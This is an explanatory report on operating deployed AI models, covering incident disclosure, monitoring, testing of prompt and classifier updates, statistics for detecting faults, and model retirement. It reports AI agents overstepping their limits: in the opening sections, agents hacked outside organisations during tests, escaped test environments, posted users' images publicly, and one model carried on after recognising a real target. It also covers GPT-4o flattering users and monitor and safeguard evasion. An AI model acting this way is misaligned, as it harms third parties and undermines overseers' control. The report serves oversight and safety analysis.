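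OpenAI has also promised to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, contact affected parties and approve a restart. The public documents name no post or person for any of these decisions, and several of the measures were still under development in August. In September, the company added a way for employees to raise concerns. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that any employee may now flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. An employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. The team that saw the message board in May could have used such a process, although it works only if people recognise what they have seen as a possible incident.

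OpenAI estimates that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is good evidence that the warning signs were detectable at the time. The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and some remarked that it was probably unauthorised.

The estimate is weaker evidence that the system would catch the next case. OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation to recognise the behaviour that had just occurred, so they were likely to succeed on this case. It also published no count of false alarms. Paging staff doesn't stop a run by itself. On 27 June the right people got an alert, understood it and let the run continue. A day would have been plenty of time to stop the agents if staff had followed the new pause rule, but it would have helped little if they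 had again let the run continue.

An earlier OpenAI test was somewhat more informative because it counted misses. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* quotes the company's account of replaying past sessions in which another internal model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and that OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. However, this test also used known cases. A stricter trial would fix the monitor's settings first and then run it for weeks on ordinary work, with a few planted incidents that its builders had never seen.

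Monitors cannot read everything with equal care. Based on this incident, long runs on tasks that may be impossible seem a sensible place to start. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

### What companies found when they looked back

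OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted other developers to search their own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day, as soon as it found runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, and on 27 July it notified the affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

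The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to about three months. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside test supplier had left the connection open. The company considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for some of the runs, but in four of them Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on.

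Anthropic stopped its tests before confirming anything, which OpenAI's staff had not done on 27 June. However, Anthropic had the advantage of having just read about OpenAI's case.

Each wider search found more cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic then extended its own search to 481 million transcripts, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes, and in August it found an incident from January that its first review had missed. The first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.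 Checking them would take 4.6 million hours if a person spent 30 minutes on each, so Anthropic used its own models to help. At that volume, any rule that gives people half an hour to rule out an alert can cover only a tiny share of flags.

OpenAI's count of incidents grew for months. At the end of July, according to CTech, a source told Reuters that the further cases in OpenAI's review were limited and that no agent in them was thought to have left the company's own network. In early September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a disused German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company admitted it had not made the episode public. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Nine days later, it added that agents had posted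 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside websites and that it had notified dozens of third parties about improper activity.

Outsiders found many of these cases before OpenAI did, according to *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). The article also shows that escalation could be slow after OpenAI found a case. Agents broke into an Australian government health data portal in June, OpenAI discovered this in August, and it notified the government on 10 September through a general inbox. Reuters had earlier reported that company lawyers discouraged investigators from widening the Hugging Face inquiry to other incidents, which OpenAI denies. If that earlier report is right, part of the delay was a choice; otherwise, the delay reflects how hard the logs are to search. OpenAI expects its review to take months more.

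Mills (2026) reported the largest figure on 26 September, writing in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, including failed attempts. Some of the incidents occurred in tests that the companies designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

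Large numbers of test runs also inflate the total. In one experiment where the task was impossible without escaping the test environment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would yield 10,000 attempts, and companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Around the same time, a person briefed on OpenAI's review put its count at roughly two dozen incidents. This is compatible with the larger total, because the smaller figure counts only episodes serious enough to investigate individually, while the larger one counts every suspect action. An escape attempt in ordinary work would be at least a near miss, but in a test designed to invite one it is a test result. A total that combines both cannot show how often deployed systems go wrong.

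## How can a deployed model's rules be changed without causing new faults?

Companies change a deployed model's rules to stop a harm, to allow requests that were wrongly blocked, or to make a product faster and cheaper. The furniture retailer's bad refunds in week 23 came from one such update, the untested prompt line about loyal customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) have far more staff and tests than the retailer, but they have also released updates with unintended effects. Each has published an account of what happened.

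### Kinds of update

The times in this table are rough guides.

| What changes | Speed | Reversal | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rule, such as a cap on refunds | Minutes | Easy | Easy: try an action just over the limit |
| Default setting, such as how long the model reasons | Minutes to hours | Easy | Moderate: the change is simple but affects every task |
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Easy if someone saved the old text | Hard: a line can affect unrelated answers |
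| Safety classifier | Hours for a new threshold, weeks for retraining | Easy if the old classifier still runs | Moderate: testers need many harmful and harmless examples |
| The model's training | Weeks or more | Slower: OpenAI needed about 24 hours in 2025 | Hardest: any behaviour may change |

Companies often patch a fault with a quick update, such as a new system prompt, and leave the lasting repair to training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 58% of the time without a system prompt and 96% of the time with the prompt from Anthropic's consumer chat service. The gap is larger than the margins of error, which were 14 and 6 points. The prompt did less to stop the model from endorsing self-harm as a way of coping, and Anthropic left that to future training. Businesses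 that rent the model directly don't get this prompt and have to write their own.

Prompt edits can also fall short of what a company wants. In July 2025, xAI's edits moved its chatbot Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the New York Times' test questions, but Grok still leaned left on topics such as abortion, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

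Access rules are the most dependable kind because ordinary software enforces them, so the retailer's $200 limit holds whatever a customer types. Lonkar (2026) argues in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that a learned classifier should never be the only thing enforcing a limit whose breach would be unacceptable.

### Updates that went wrong

| Update | Time in use | Why checks missed the problem | First remedy |
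|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 34 days | Tests found a small loss, which Anthropic accepted | Restored the old default |
| Claude Code: clearing old reasoning | 15 days | The bug needed a session left idle for an hour | Fixed the bug |
| Claude Code: limits on answer length | 4 days | The evaluations were too narrow | Removed the line |
| ChatGPT: GPT-4o update | 4 days before rollback began | No release test measured flattery | Edited the system prompt |
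| Grok: old instructions restored | 16 hours | xAI had changed code and did not mean to change the instructions | Switched off the bot's replies |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to medium on 4 March 2026 because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had found medium effort much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Users soon complained that the product felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it unchanged, and the company went back to the old default on 7 April. It had measured the loss in capability but misjudged how much users would mind, so better tests would not have helped much.

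The caching bug of 26 March got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from the people trying to reproduce it, who took more than a week to confirm the cause. The bug also made the system reprocess text it would normally have stored, and Anthropic believes this used up customers' allowances faster than expected. After the fix on 10 April, the company ran its code review tool on the faulty code again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

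The prompt line of 16 April, which capped final answers, also limited text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The company says the line caused the harm in combination with other prompt changes.

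From 26 March to 7 April, the reasoning change and the caching bug were both live and affected different users, so the complaints looked inconsistent. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to keep testing individual lines, and to use tools that make prompt changes easier to review. It will also use a soak period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less capable, and have more staff use the same version as the public. These controls would probably have caught the length limits, since a broad evaluation eventually did. They would catch another caching bug only if someone tests sessions that users have left and resumed.

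OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 also combined changes that had looked good separately. The company adjusted how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, and began basing part of its reward on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The trial with a small group of users measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI now treats behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when trial results look good.

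xAI's trouble began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, when a code change added outdated instructions to those of Grok's account on the social network X. Grok was soon posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. In the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI describes removing and varying lines until it had found three culprits. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so a hateful thread drew a hateful reply. xAI deleted the added instructions and replayed the threads that had set Grok off.

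In its statement, xAI blamed only the code change, but that may not be the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

xAI noticed the problem by the next morning because the posts were public and shocking. OpenAI needed about two days to recognise flattery, and Anthropic needed weeks to explain a modest loss of quality that came and went.

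### A sound change, step by step

A sound update starts with a written reason. The retailer's product manager might write that repeat customers complain when the assistant refuses a return one day late, that the new instruction should help only those customers, and that refunds for returns more than a week late must not rise. Testers then know what to look for, and nobody can change the standard after seeing the results. The team should also sort the change by risk at this stage, as nuclear plants do before they modify equipment. In Lonkar's scheme, new wording may need only light checks, while a change to payments or sensitive data needs stricter approval and a narrower trial.

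An engineer then records the exact text before and after the change, with the date, the approver, the model and the settings. xAI, now SpaceXAI, keeps a public record of Grok's prompts, and a week after the antisemitic posts the software developer Willison (2025) could link to the exact lines of another Grok fix. But he noticed that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published history. A record kept by hand can omit the change that caused a fault, and Willison urged the company to update its record automatically whenever it changes the live prompt.

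Next, staff measure the effect of the new line. Testing it alone isn't enough, because instructions interact. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under 27 prompts. The prompts combined three output formats, three personas (none, a developer or a senior expert) and three levels of urgency. For each prompt that used all three kinds of instruction, the researchers compared the actual score, Y, with the score they would expect if the separate effects simply added up:

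I = Y − (Y₀ + Δ_format + Δ_persona + Δ_urgency)

Here Y₀ is the score without any of the three instructions, and each Δ is the change when one of them is added alone. Suppose a model scores 80% with none of them. A required format lowers the score by 1 point, a persona raises it by 1 point and urgency makes no difference, so the expected score with all three is 80%. If the actual score is 68%, the interaction I is −12 points, which testing each instruction alone would not have revealed.

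Jadhav and colleagues found an interaction of −12.2 points, or 20 problems, in GPT-4o-mini. This was the largest in the GPT-4o family, and the smallest were about 3 points, or only five problems. The two GPT-4.1 models were resistant to the effect, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did better when it had to use a structured format. All five models are old by now, but the differences between them are a good reason to test a prompt change on every model that will run it.

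A 20-line prompt has more than a million possible combinations of lines, too many to test. Removing one line at a time from the full prompt takes only 21 versions, including the full one, and measures each line's effect while the others are in place. Anthropic found its 3% drop this way.

If the tests go well, a staged rollout limits the damage from any faults they missed. The retailer might send 5% of conversations to the new prompt, then 25%, then all of them. Lonkar would also limit the tools and money available during the first stage, set the stopping conditions in advance and name someone who may stop the rollout. Nobody should edit the prompt during the trial, because users would then get an untested version. Even a small stage can reach many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a 1% stage would have reached about 5 million.

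The soak period before a change is released to more users has to last long enough for faults to appear. Claude Code's caching bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, and a refund prompt written in October may not face its hardest cases until customers return Christmas presents in January. Emergency fixes can't wait that long. Operators can reasonably release a rule immediately if it tightens a limit, then monitor it, but hold a rule that loosens a limit for the full soak period.

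Staff have to finish the last step, planning the rollback, before the rollout starts. Lonkar recommends keeping the earlier configuration, the matching tool versions and a copy of any stored memory the update might alter. Lonkar also recommends practising the recovery. After a rollback, staff should confirm that it worked. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one user found that the length limits were still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

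### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 70% of cases correctly, and a new prompt lowers this to 67%. Three more customers in every hundred would get a wrong answer, but a small test could show a gap of that size by chance. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks per version is:

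n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The normal curve gives 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary randomly, and 0.03 is the fall to be detected. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many tasks.

Running both versions on the same tasks needs far fewer. Some tasks are harder than others, and with separate sets one version may happen to get more of the hard ones. With a shared set, that source of chance disappears. Tasks that both versions solve, or that both fail, give no information about which version is better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, therefore count only the flips, the tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails. Their method adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the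 versions are equally good, flips should go each way equally often, like tosses of a fair coin. With f as the share of tasks that flip, the number needed is approximately:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f ÷ 0.03²

If 10% of tasks flip between right and wrong, the test needs about 870 tasks. In a typical test of that size, about 87 tasks would flip, 57 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. At two runs per task, the retailer would need 1,740 runs in total instead of 7,520.

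The saving depends on the share of answers that flip. Kübler and colleagues give 10% as typical for models compressed to cut running costs, and a new prompt may well change more answers than that. At 30%, the retailer would need about 2,620 tasks. Language models also flip some answers even when nothing has changed, so it helps to compare two runs of the old version first. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping tasks that are unlikely to flip, which let them cut one benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the useful tasks.

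The retailer has only 300 old refund cases. At a 10% flip rate, running each case once per version would detect the 3-point fall less than 40% of the time, though it would probably have detected a change as large as the tripling of late refunds. If staff test 20 lines separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), so they should retest any suspicious line on fresh cases.

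### Missed harm and blocked harmless requests

Tightening a model's rules usually makes it help with fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic's consumer prompt for Fable 5 cut the share of harmful test requests that the model helped with from 3.1% to 1.5%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests on sensitive subjects from 0.01% to 0.49%.

Anthropic made a much larger trade-off in biology when it released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost every biology question and passed it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A revision on 7 August cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%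 in testing.

Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then made new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. Ordinary questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now mostly get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. Anthropic also still blocks some harmless questions close to the boundary as a safety margin.

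Suppose users ask a million biology questions a day, 20 of them dangerous. A broad classifier blocks 400,000 harmless questions and misses one dangerous question. A narrower classifier blocks 60,000 harmless questions and misses two dangerous ones, so users get answers to 340,000 more harmless questions a day and one more dangerous question. Starting with the broad classifier is defensible if that extra answer could help someone build a weapon, because blocked users can ask elsewhere and nobody can undo an epidemic. The broad classifier is hard to justify if the worst result is a bad diet tip.

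A better classifier can avoid this trade-off by distinguishing the two kinds of question more accurately, and Anthropic says its new classifier does so. Anthropic published a figure for the fall in blocked questions but none for missed harm, writing only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Operators need both error rates, before and after the change, to know whether a classifier has improved or just become more lenient.

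### Telling users about a limit

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, users saw a notice whenever its cybersecurity or biology limits sent a request to a weaker model. Anthropic's safeguards also deliberately weakened answers, without notifying users, when they detected work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. The original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, listed methods such as modifying the prompt and steering the model's internal activity.

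Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that critics called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic had disclosed the limit in a 319-page document, but users could not tell when it had weakened an answer. Within two days of the launch, the company apologised and said it would visibly send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

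Anthropic also gave reasons for keeping a limit hidden, in a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible limit to find its edges, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden limit can be narrower, which lets the company release it sooner and block fewer harmless requests. Probing is a real concern, since testers from the UK AI Security Institute found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards for single questions within a few hours, according to Anthropic's system card. Goldman also reported that Anthropic warned of more wrongly blocked requests as it refined its classifiers.

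The case against secrecy is stronger. A researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may waste days on it or publish a false result. If she doesn't know about a mistaken block, she can't appeal it or switch to another tool. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, accepts Anthropic's reasons for the limit but calls the secrecy a serious mistake.

Secrecy also makes ordinary faults harder to find. Anthropic credits users' reports with helping it identify and fix the Claude Code problems. If a company may secretly weaken its model's answers, users can't tell a deliberate limit from a fault, and they have less reason to believe the company when it says nothing has changed. A sensible compromise is to notify users each time a limit applies and give a general reason, while keeping the detailed rules and thresholds private.

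Users also want to know about changes that are not meant to restrict them. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had published test scores using one system prompt and then changed the prompt without notice. OpenAI did not announce its GPT-4o update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It now promises to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

### Updates that agents propose for themselves

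Some agents can now propose changes to their own prompts, memories, tools and procedures. The AIR system, which writes a new guardrail after each incident, is an early example. Its guardrails only block actions, so a bad one usually does no worse than make a task fail. An agent that could loosen its own limits would be more dangerous, especially if it also judged whether the change had worked.

Lonkar's paper, from November 2026, sets out a procedure for deciding which proposed changes to keep. The agent may develop a proposal by any method, but the proposal is then frozen, and a separate process tests it on new tasks not used in its design. The proposal must beat the current version on at least one chosen goal by a margin set beforehand. It must also pass fixed checks, such as those on tool permissions, regardless of any gain in performance. The change becomes permanent only after a limited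 live trial.

The proposal must also preserve a list of protected abilities, which operators test against a fixed earlier version. If they compared each update only with the one before it and allowed a one-point loss each time, 20 updates could lose 20 points without any of them failing. Using a fixed version keeps the total loss within one limit. When operators replace the fixed version, they have to test the new one against the old one and add any permitted loss to the running total.

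The procedure also corrects for automatic graders that are too generous. People, or a program that can check the answers, score a separate sample of the same kind of tasks, and the difference shows how far the grader overrates the proposal. The test then uses a cautious estimate of the true gain:

L = d − h − U

Here d is the average gain measured by the grader, h is an allowance for sampling error and U is a high estimate of how much the grader overstates the gain. A change passes only if L exceeds the required gain. Because an agent can keep proposing changes until one passes by luck, each new proposal gets a smaller share of a total 5% error allowance.

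Lonkar tested the calculation in a simulation with no real agent. Each setting had 3,000 campaigns of ten proposals. Each proposal was equally likely to be helpful, with a true gain of 0.25, or harmful, with a true loss of 0.10. The required gain was 0.05. When the grader overrated proposals by 0.25, a rule without the correction accepted at least one harmful proposal in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. The corrected rule accepted none at any of the three levels of overrating tested. However, it accepted only 53% to 76% of the helpful proposals with 5,000 tasks in each sample. It accepted all of them with 20,000, the next size tested.

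The uncorrected rule failed because an error of 0.25 made a true loss of 0.10 look like a gain of 0.15. The correction can fail in the same way. In another simulation, the grader scored the test tasks 0.25 too high, but scored the tasks used to check it only 0.05 too high. Harmful proposals therefore still appeared to gain 0.10 after the correction, and all 3,000 campaigns accepted at least one.

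The full procedure also needs far too many scored comparisons for a shop that wants to change one line. In Lonkar's example, the first proposal needs about 85,000 for each measure and the hundredth about 232,000. The retailer could still use the parts that take less work. If its assistant proposed a new refund rule, staff could freeze the wording, test it on cases the assistant had never seen, compare it with the version from week 9 and keep the $200 limit where the assistant can't change it.

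## What upkeep does a deployed model need between planned changes?

A deployed system can get worse even when nobody has touched its model, prompt or filters. Suppose the furniture retailer leaves its assistant alone after week 30. The shop starts selling garden furniture, and customers ask about rust and frost, which none of the 300 old refund cases cover. A new law lengthens the return period, but the assistant still quotes the old one from an outdated document. Someone posts a wording online that gets past the safety classifier. The supplier moves the model to different servers and doesn't tell its customers, because it expects no effect.

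Some of these faults are hard to trace to a single component. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current and a technician follows it, yet no component seems to have failed on its own. Text that an attacker has planted in an agent's memory has to be removed separately, because blocking the page it came from leaves it in place.

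### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, explains how faults in the software that runs Claude made some of its answers worse in August and early September. The company runs its models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on each.

| Fault | Began | Main fix | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
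| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | 4 September | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Very unlikely tokens got a high probability | 25 August | 2 September | Some requests to Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 |
| The likeliest token sometimes dropped out | 25–26 August | 4 September, and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5 for certain, Opus 3 probably |

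The first fault stayed small for more than three weeks. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the way the company spreads requests over its servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users could get several bad answers in a row while most people noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Customers who used Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud were much less affected, with at most 0.18% of requests misrouted at the peak.

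The second fault was easier to recognise, since it could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer. The third came from a repair to Anthropic's software for Google's chips. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that this software sometimes dropped the most likely next token, and staff added a workaround. Parts of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and parts at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to remove this mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.

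The workaround had been hiding another bug, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with the exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

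Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, spot checks and a release to a small group first. They missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still passes the test. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. On 12 September the company added Opus 3 to the affected models listed in its public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025). Ten minutes later it wrote that it had found the causes and deployed mitigations.

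Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that customers use. It still had problems, which it traced in April 2026 to changes in Claude Code. Those faults were in the product around the model, so tests of the servers would probably have missed them.

### How many ratings does it take to see a fault?

A fault that affects few requests almost disappears in an average. Suppose users normally complain about 5% of the answers they rate, and a fault doubles that to 10% in 2% of traffic. The overall rate becomes:

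0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 10% = 5.1%

A complaint rate measured from n ratings varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ n). If the operator wants few false alarms, it can wait until the rate has moved by three standard errors. For a rise of 0.1 percentage points, that takes:

n = 9 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 430,000 ratings

Among the affected 2% alone, the rise is 5 percentage points:

n = 9 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 170 ratings

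To collect 170 ratings from a fiftieth of the traffic, the operator needs about 8,500 in all, still far fewer than 430,000. With 170 ratings from the affected slice or 430,000 overall, the expected rise only just reaches the alarm line, so the alarm would sound about half the time. An 80% chance of an alarm takes roughly 330 ratings from the slice or 700,000 overall.

The same arithmetic may explain why Anthropic's first fault was so hard to see. The company has not published its complaint rates, but if misrouting also doubled complaints on affected requests from 5% to 10%, detecting the rise in the overall rate would take about 2.7 million ratings with 0.8% of traffic misrouted, and about 6,700 with 16% misrouted.

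The operator can only check the right slice if it has recorded which server, chip and software version handled each request. It also has to check many slices, because it doesn't know in advance where the fault is. With 50 slices and a daily check on each, chance alone will set off an alarm every week or two. Repeating the check on fresh ratings gets rid of most of these false alarms.

None of this helps the retailer much. If its assistant gets ten ratings a day, 8,500 would take more than two years.

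### Fixed tests, live samples and user reports

A small operator can run the same test cases against the live assistant every day. If the score drops, the system has probably changed. If the score holds while complaints rise, the customers or the facts have probably changed. The tests have to go through the same servers, filters and tools as real requests, or they will miss a fault like Anthropic's. They also need new cases from time to time to cover new attacks.

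Results from Rabanser and colleagues support including reworded copies of each case. When they made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the formats of dates and data fields, most of the 15 models lost little accuracy. Paraphrased instructions caused more problems, and some models handled them much better than others. A retailer that opens in a new region, where people phrase requests differently, may therefore see more errors even if every tool works.

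Staff can learn little from fixed tests about requests nobody thought of, so they also need to score a random sample of real conversations. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking how often the system declines to answer, how often people overrule it and how often its tools return errors. Changes in what users ask can give an earlier warning. The retailer would have seen the word "rust" appear in its conversations before the first complaint about bad advice.

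It isn't yet safe to sample only the answers the model is unsure about. Doing so would take less work, but the operator would miss many failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that they succeed closer to 80% of the time on tasks they rate at 80%. But on GAIA, a benchmark of web research and multi-step reasoning, they have not become noticeably better at rating their failures lower than their successes, and some of the newest models were worse.

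User reports can reveal faults that tests weren't designed to catch, and Anthropic says they helped it isolate all three of its bugs. But reports are a poor measure of how common a fault is, because annoyed users write more often than satisfied ones, and some users never notice that an answer is wrong.

Someone who checks a daily score and reacts to every dip will get many false alarms. Pan and colleagues recommend calibrating the score first and then applying a sequential test, which limits the risk of false alarms as data keep arriving. Where to set the alarm depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a late one. For the retailer, a needless hour of reading conversations is much less harmful than a week of leaked addresses.

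### Failures per unit of use

An incident list usually records failures but not the total number of cases, so it doesn't show how often a system fails. Twelve wrong refunds out of 4,000 is a serious problem, but the same number out of 400,000 may be better than human staff manage. The list can also grow because people search harder, as OpenAI's count did after the Hugging Face breach. For these reasons, Pan and colleagues use incident lists only to sort causes and refuse to calculate rates from them.

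Records from self-driving cars show the difference. The cars' makers had to report to California both mileage and disengagements, in which a car leaves self-driving mode. The records run from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2%, could be chance |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
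| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1%, could be chance |

Waymo had almost four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but Zoox's rate per mile was seven times higher. Under the simplest statistical model, Waymo's improvement over time was 1.9 standard errors from zero, which looks like weak evidence of progress. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as expected under that model, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 1.3. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring and not report progress. Disengagements are an imperfect measure of danger, because a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over.

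Pan and colleagues propose counting AI agents' failures per tool call or per hour of work, rather than per mile driven. They know of no public collection of agent failures that also records use, software versions and settings over time. Some companies could calculate these failure rates for their own systems. Anthropic already has a rate for its hacking tests, because it counted all the runs as well as the ones that went wrong.

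A record without failures also needs to include the number of attempts. If the retailer's assistant has made 10,000 order lookups without leaking an address, the true leak rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. This is the same arithmetic used to work out that catching a one-in-100 fault takes 300 tries. After only 100 lookups without a leak, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

Rates should also be weighed by severity. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average harm when it does. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and the accuracy of stated confidence. It leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would otherwise look good on average. In their simulated airline help desk, wrong charges and refunds were the most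 common violations for every model. The newest models broke far fewer rules, but over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only moderately on the help desk and barely on GAIA.

### Fixed versions and notice of retirement

Customers can avoid some supplier changes by asking for a fixed version of a model. Suppliers often offer a dated name that stays with one version and a shorter name that can move to another. Google Cloud's auto-updated names, for example, always point to the latest stable Gemini model, so a customer who uses one can get a new model without changing anything. A fixed version would not have helped in August 2025, when the faults were in the servers.

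Vendors also shut down fixed versions. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's customer forum, a developer asked whether the name gpt-5-mini would still work after the dated version behind it shut down. OpenAI now lists both the name and the dated version for shutdown on 11 December 2026. The recommended replacement can also change. The thread quotes GPT-5.5 as the successor to GPT-5, but OpenAI's current list gives GPT-6.1 Sol, so a customer who has already tested GPT-5.5 may have to test again.

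| Model | Promised minimum | Announced | Ends | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, for developers | 6 months | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o, for developers | 6 months | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 days | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

OpenAI promises six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and image models, and as little as two weeks for previews. It says it may give less notice over safety or compliance concerns, but its list of model shutdowns gives no reason for the short notice on GPT-4o. A user on the OpenAI community forum complained in a thread title of a shutdown "without required notice", and the complaint looks justified under the published terms.

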